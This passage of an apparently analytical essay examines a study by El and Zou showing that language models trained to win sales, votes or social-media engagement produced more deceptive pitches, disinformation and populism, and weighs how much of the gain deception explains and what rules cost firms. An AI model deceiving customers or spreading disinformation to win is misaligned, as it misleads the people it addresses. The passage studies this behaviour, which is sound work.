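| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more deceptive pitches, and the 14.0% rise came in the run that gained 5.9 points. That rise is small in absolute terms, about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the deception check three times on each set of pitches. In two of those checks, the rate of deceptive pitches was 2.54% for both the untrained Llama and the version with text feedback, so the whole difference comes from the remaining check. The election summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism.

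The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is large, but it comes from a single run. Llama's posts won more often after training, yet they contained less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar traits, deceptive pitches and populism again increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

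The gain seems to carry over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. If one firm used the trained model and a rival used the untrained one, they would split sales roughly 56 to 44, close to the 60 to 40 split in the two-firm game.

But deception can explain only part of that gain. Llama with text feedback won 5.9 more comparisons per hundred than an even split, while its deceptive pitches rose by only 0.3 per hundred. Even if every additional deceptive pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation gives at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. A firm that removed the false messages might keep most of the advantage, in which case the price of a ban on deception would be low.

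El and Zou didn't train a model under such a ban, so they don't measure its price. Their results are better evidence that training for success can introduce unwanted violations than that companies must give up much to avoid them. A company under this kind of pressure might keep a rule but fail to check whether its model still obeyed it.

Another limitation is that simulated customers can't return a product when a claim about it turns out to be false, such as the invented claim that a protective watch case was made of silicone. El and Zou observe that real users have other sources of information and may punish fabrication. The human participants only compared descriptions, so their choices don't show what would happen after delivery. Over repeated purchases, deception might cost a firm more than it earned.

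Suppliers can also impose rules on their customers. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job, though it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. Such a rule binds every firm that uses the supplier, but El and Zou could still run their election experiments on models that anyone can download.

### Why the total price predicts pressure poorly

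A company deciding whether to relax a rule compares the gain from the next violation with its cost. The total price doesn't determine that gain. Suppose two rules each add an average of 60 seconds per trip. Breaking the first saves 60 seconds on every trip, and breaking the second saves 600 seconds on one trip in ten. If each violation costs the company the equivalent of 100 seconds in fines and lost goodwill, it will obey the first rule and break the second whenever doing so saves time, for an average gain of 50 seconds per trip.

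The shadow price of a rule, meaning the gain from allowing one more violation, is usually highest when the rule is strictest. In Craftax, for example, the agent's first kills earned it more points each than later ones. A company with a complete ban may therefore face more pressure to allow a few exceptions than a company that already allows some, even if the second company could gain more by dropping a different rule.

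The baseline matters because a company competes with its actual rivals, who may be far from the optimal amoral policy. If those rivals obey the speed limit, a car that also slows down for pedestrians is about 6% slower than theirs on the first simulated trip, although its published price, measured against the optimal amoral policy, is 21%. If all of a company's rivals follow the same rule it does, the rule puts it at no disadvantage, whatever the price.

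How customers respond determines what the lost time is worth. In the two-firm game, the faster cars might save a minute per trip, which shifts 10 in earnings from one firm to the other. If passengers barely notice the minute and only 2 in earnings shifts, an expected penalty of 3 is enough to keep both firms compliant. The price of morality is a minute in both cases. If passengers avoided a firm after news that one of its cars had hit a child, relaxing its constraints could lose the firm customers even without a fine.

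Investors might react differently from customers, since they can see the number of trips per car more easily than the risk of a rare accident. The evidence on customers doesn't measure how investors react.

Publishing a price would add to the pressure only if it changed what companies believed. A carmaker already knows that speeding shortens trips, but it may overestimate how much performance it loses to a rule about pedestrians. In that case, a measured price of 6% would weaken the argument for relaxing the rule. A company that had never considered the trade-off might see a figure of 94% as a reason to relax the rule, even if most of that figure came from an odd baseline or a mistake in how the developers wrote the rule.
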